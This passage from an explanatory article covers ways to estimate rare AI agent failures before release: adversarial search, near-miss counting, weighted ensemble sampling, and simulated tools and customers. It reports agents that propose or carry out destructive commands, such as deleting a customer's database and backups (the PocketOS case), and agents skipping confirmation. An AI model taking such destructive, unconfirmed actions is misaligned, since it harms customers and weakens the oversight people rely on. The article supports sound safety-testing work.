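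Jones and colleagues describe how an adversarial search can produce failures so contrived that no user would meet them, and how it can miss real ones because it tries the wrong kind of attack or stops too early. If 1,000 attacks of one type all fail, the rule of three puts an upper limit of 0.3% on that type's success rate, but it gives no limit for types nobody tried. Adversarial testing is still indispensable for failures too rare for replay to detect, and OpenAI continues to use it for them.

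### Near misses

A near miss is an event that stops one step short of the severe failure. For example, an agent proposes a command that would delete a customer's database, and the customer refuses to confirm it. Near misses are more common than severe failures, so a canary release can reveal them sooner.

If every severe failure begins with such a proposal, then

probability of a deletion = probability of a proposal × share of proposals carried out

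Parulekar and Liu apply the same principle in more steps. They write a tiny probability as a product of larger ones, each the probability of reaching the next level of danger from the previous level.

Suppose the old agent proposes a destructive command once in 10,000 responses, and one proposal in 100 is carried out, so the deletion rate is one in a million responses. The example canary would produce ten proposals a day but only one deletion every ten days. With a baseline of equal size, it would take about two days to detect a doubling of proposals and about 200 days to detect a doubling of deletions.

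The count of proposals predicts deletions only if the share carried out is the same for both versions. A new agent might make half as many destructive proposals but ask for confirmation less often, so that four in 100 are carried out instead of one. Near misses would then fall by half while deletions doubled. The prediction also fails if the same harm can happen another way, such as through a faulty script that overwrites the data without using any command the detector recognises.

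A team can measure the share instead of assuming it by restarting the new agent many times from each recorded near miss in a simulated environment and counting how often it goes on to delete the data. If the share is 1%, 10,000 restarts give about 100 deletions, enough to estimate the share to within about 20% of its true value. This estimate is reliable only if the simulated customers respond as real ones would.

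*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea within a single answer. The program starts many answers to the same request, pauses them at intervals, and sorts them into groups by how close they seem to failure. It makes extra copies of answers that look dangerous, drops some that look harmless, and adjusts the weights so that each group keeps its total probability.

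Suppose 2 of 100 unfinished answers look dangerous. The program might continue with 50 copies of those two, which together carry a weight of 2%, and 50 of the harmless-looking answers, which together carry 98%. Each dangerous-looking copy then has a weight of 0.04%. If five of those copies end in failure and no other answer does, the estimated failure probability is 5 × 0.04%, or 0.2%.

This estimate is unbiased even if the warning sign is useless, because the harmless-looking answers stay in the sample with their full weight. A poor warning sign only makes the estimate less precise. An estimate from a canary that counts only near misses can be biased if the warning sign is poor.

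### Simulated tools for agents

Agents are the hardest systems to test without live exposure, because their answers depend on what their tools return. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and the files and websites it used last month have since changed. Williams and colleagues point out that giving the candidate access to the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

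They therefore used another model to simulate the tools' responses. In a test with about 120,000 recorded tasks by OpenAI employees, this simulator could see the original task and its results, run commands on a copy of the code as it was at the time, look up past tool responses, and use read-only access to network services. A third model then tried to tell real runs from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, which is about as often as it would by guessing.

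When they simulated GPT-5.4 in this way, its rates of misbehaviour were close to those in real use. But a simulation can look convincing on average yet omit the unusual events that lead to severe failures. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool errors often provoke bad behaviour. The simulator can copy such errors from the original run, but this helps less when the new model's actions differ from those in that run.

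Nubank, a digital bank, also simulates its customers. In *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), a model plays customers who want help with a bank card, and invented tool responses replace the bank's own systems. The simulation ranked four versions of an agent that the bank had already released. It placed the best and worst correctly but swapped the middle two. The simulated customers were too talkative. They used 50 words or fewer in only 22% of conversations, compared with 89% for real customers.

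The simulation was still useful for choosing what to try on real customers. The bank tested 29 configurations in over 16,000 simulated conversations. In a live trial, the selected model raised the share of cases resolved without human help by 8.8 percentage points. The simulation also exposed a configuration that could not process tool calls at all. But each configuration had only about 550 conversations. Even if none of them failed, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 180, so a simulation of this size is a test for common defects.

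Alcobaça and colleagues say that invented tool responses do not test the behaviour of the bank's own systems, delays, stored data or side effects. These can determine how much harm an action does. A simulated cloud provider could have shown that an agent would send the command that deleted PocketOS's database. It would have shown the loss of the backups only if the simulator had included the fact that the same command deletes them.
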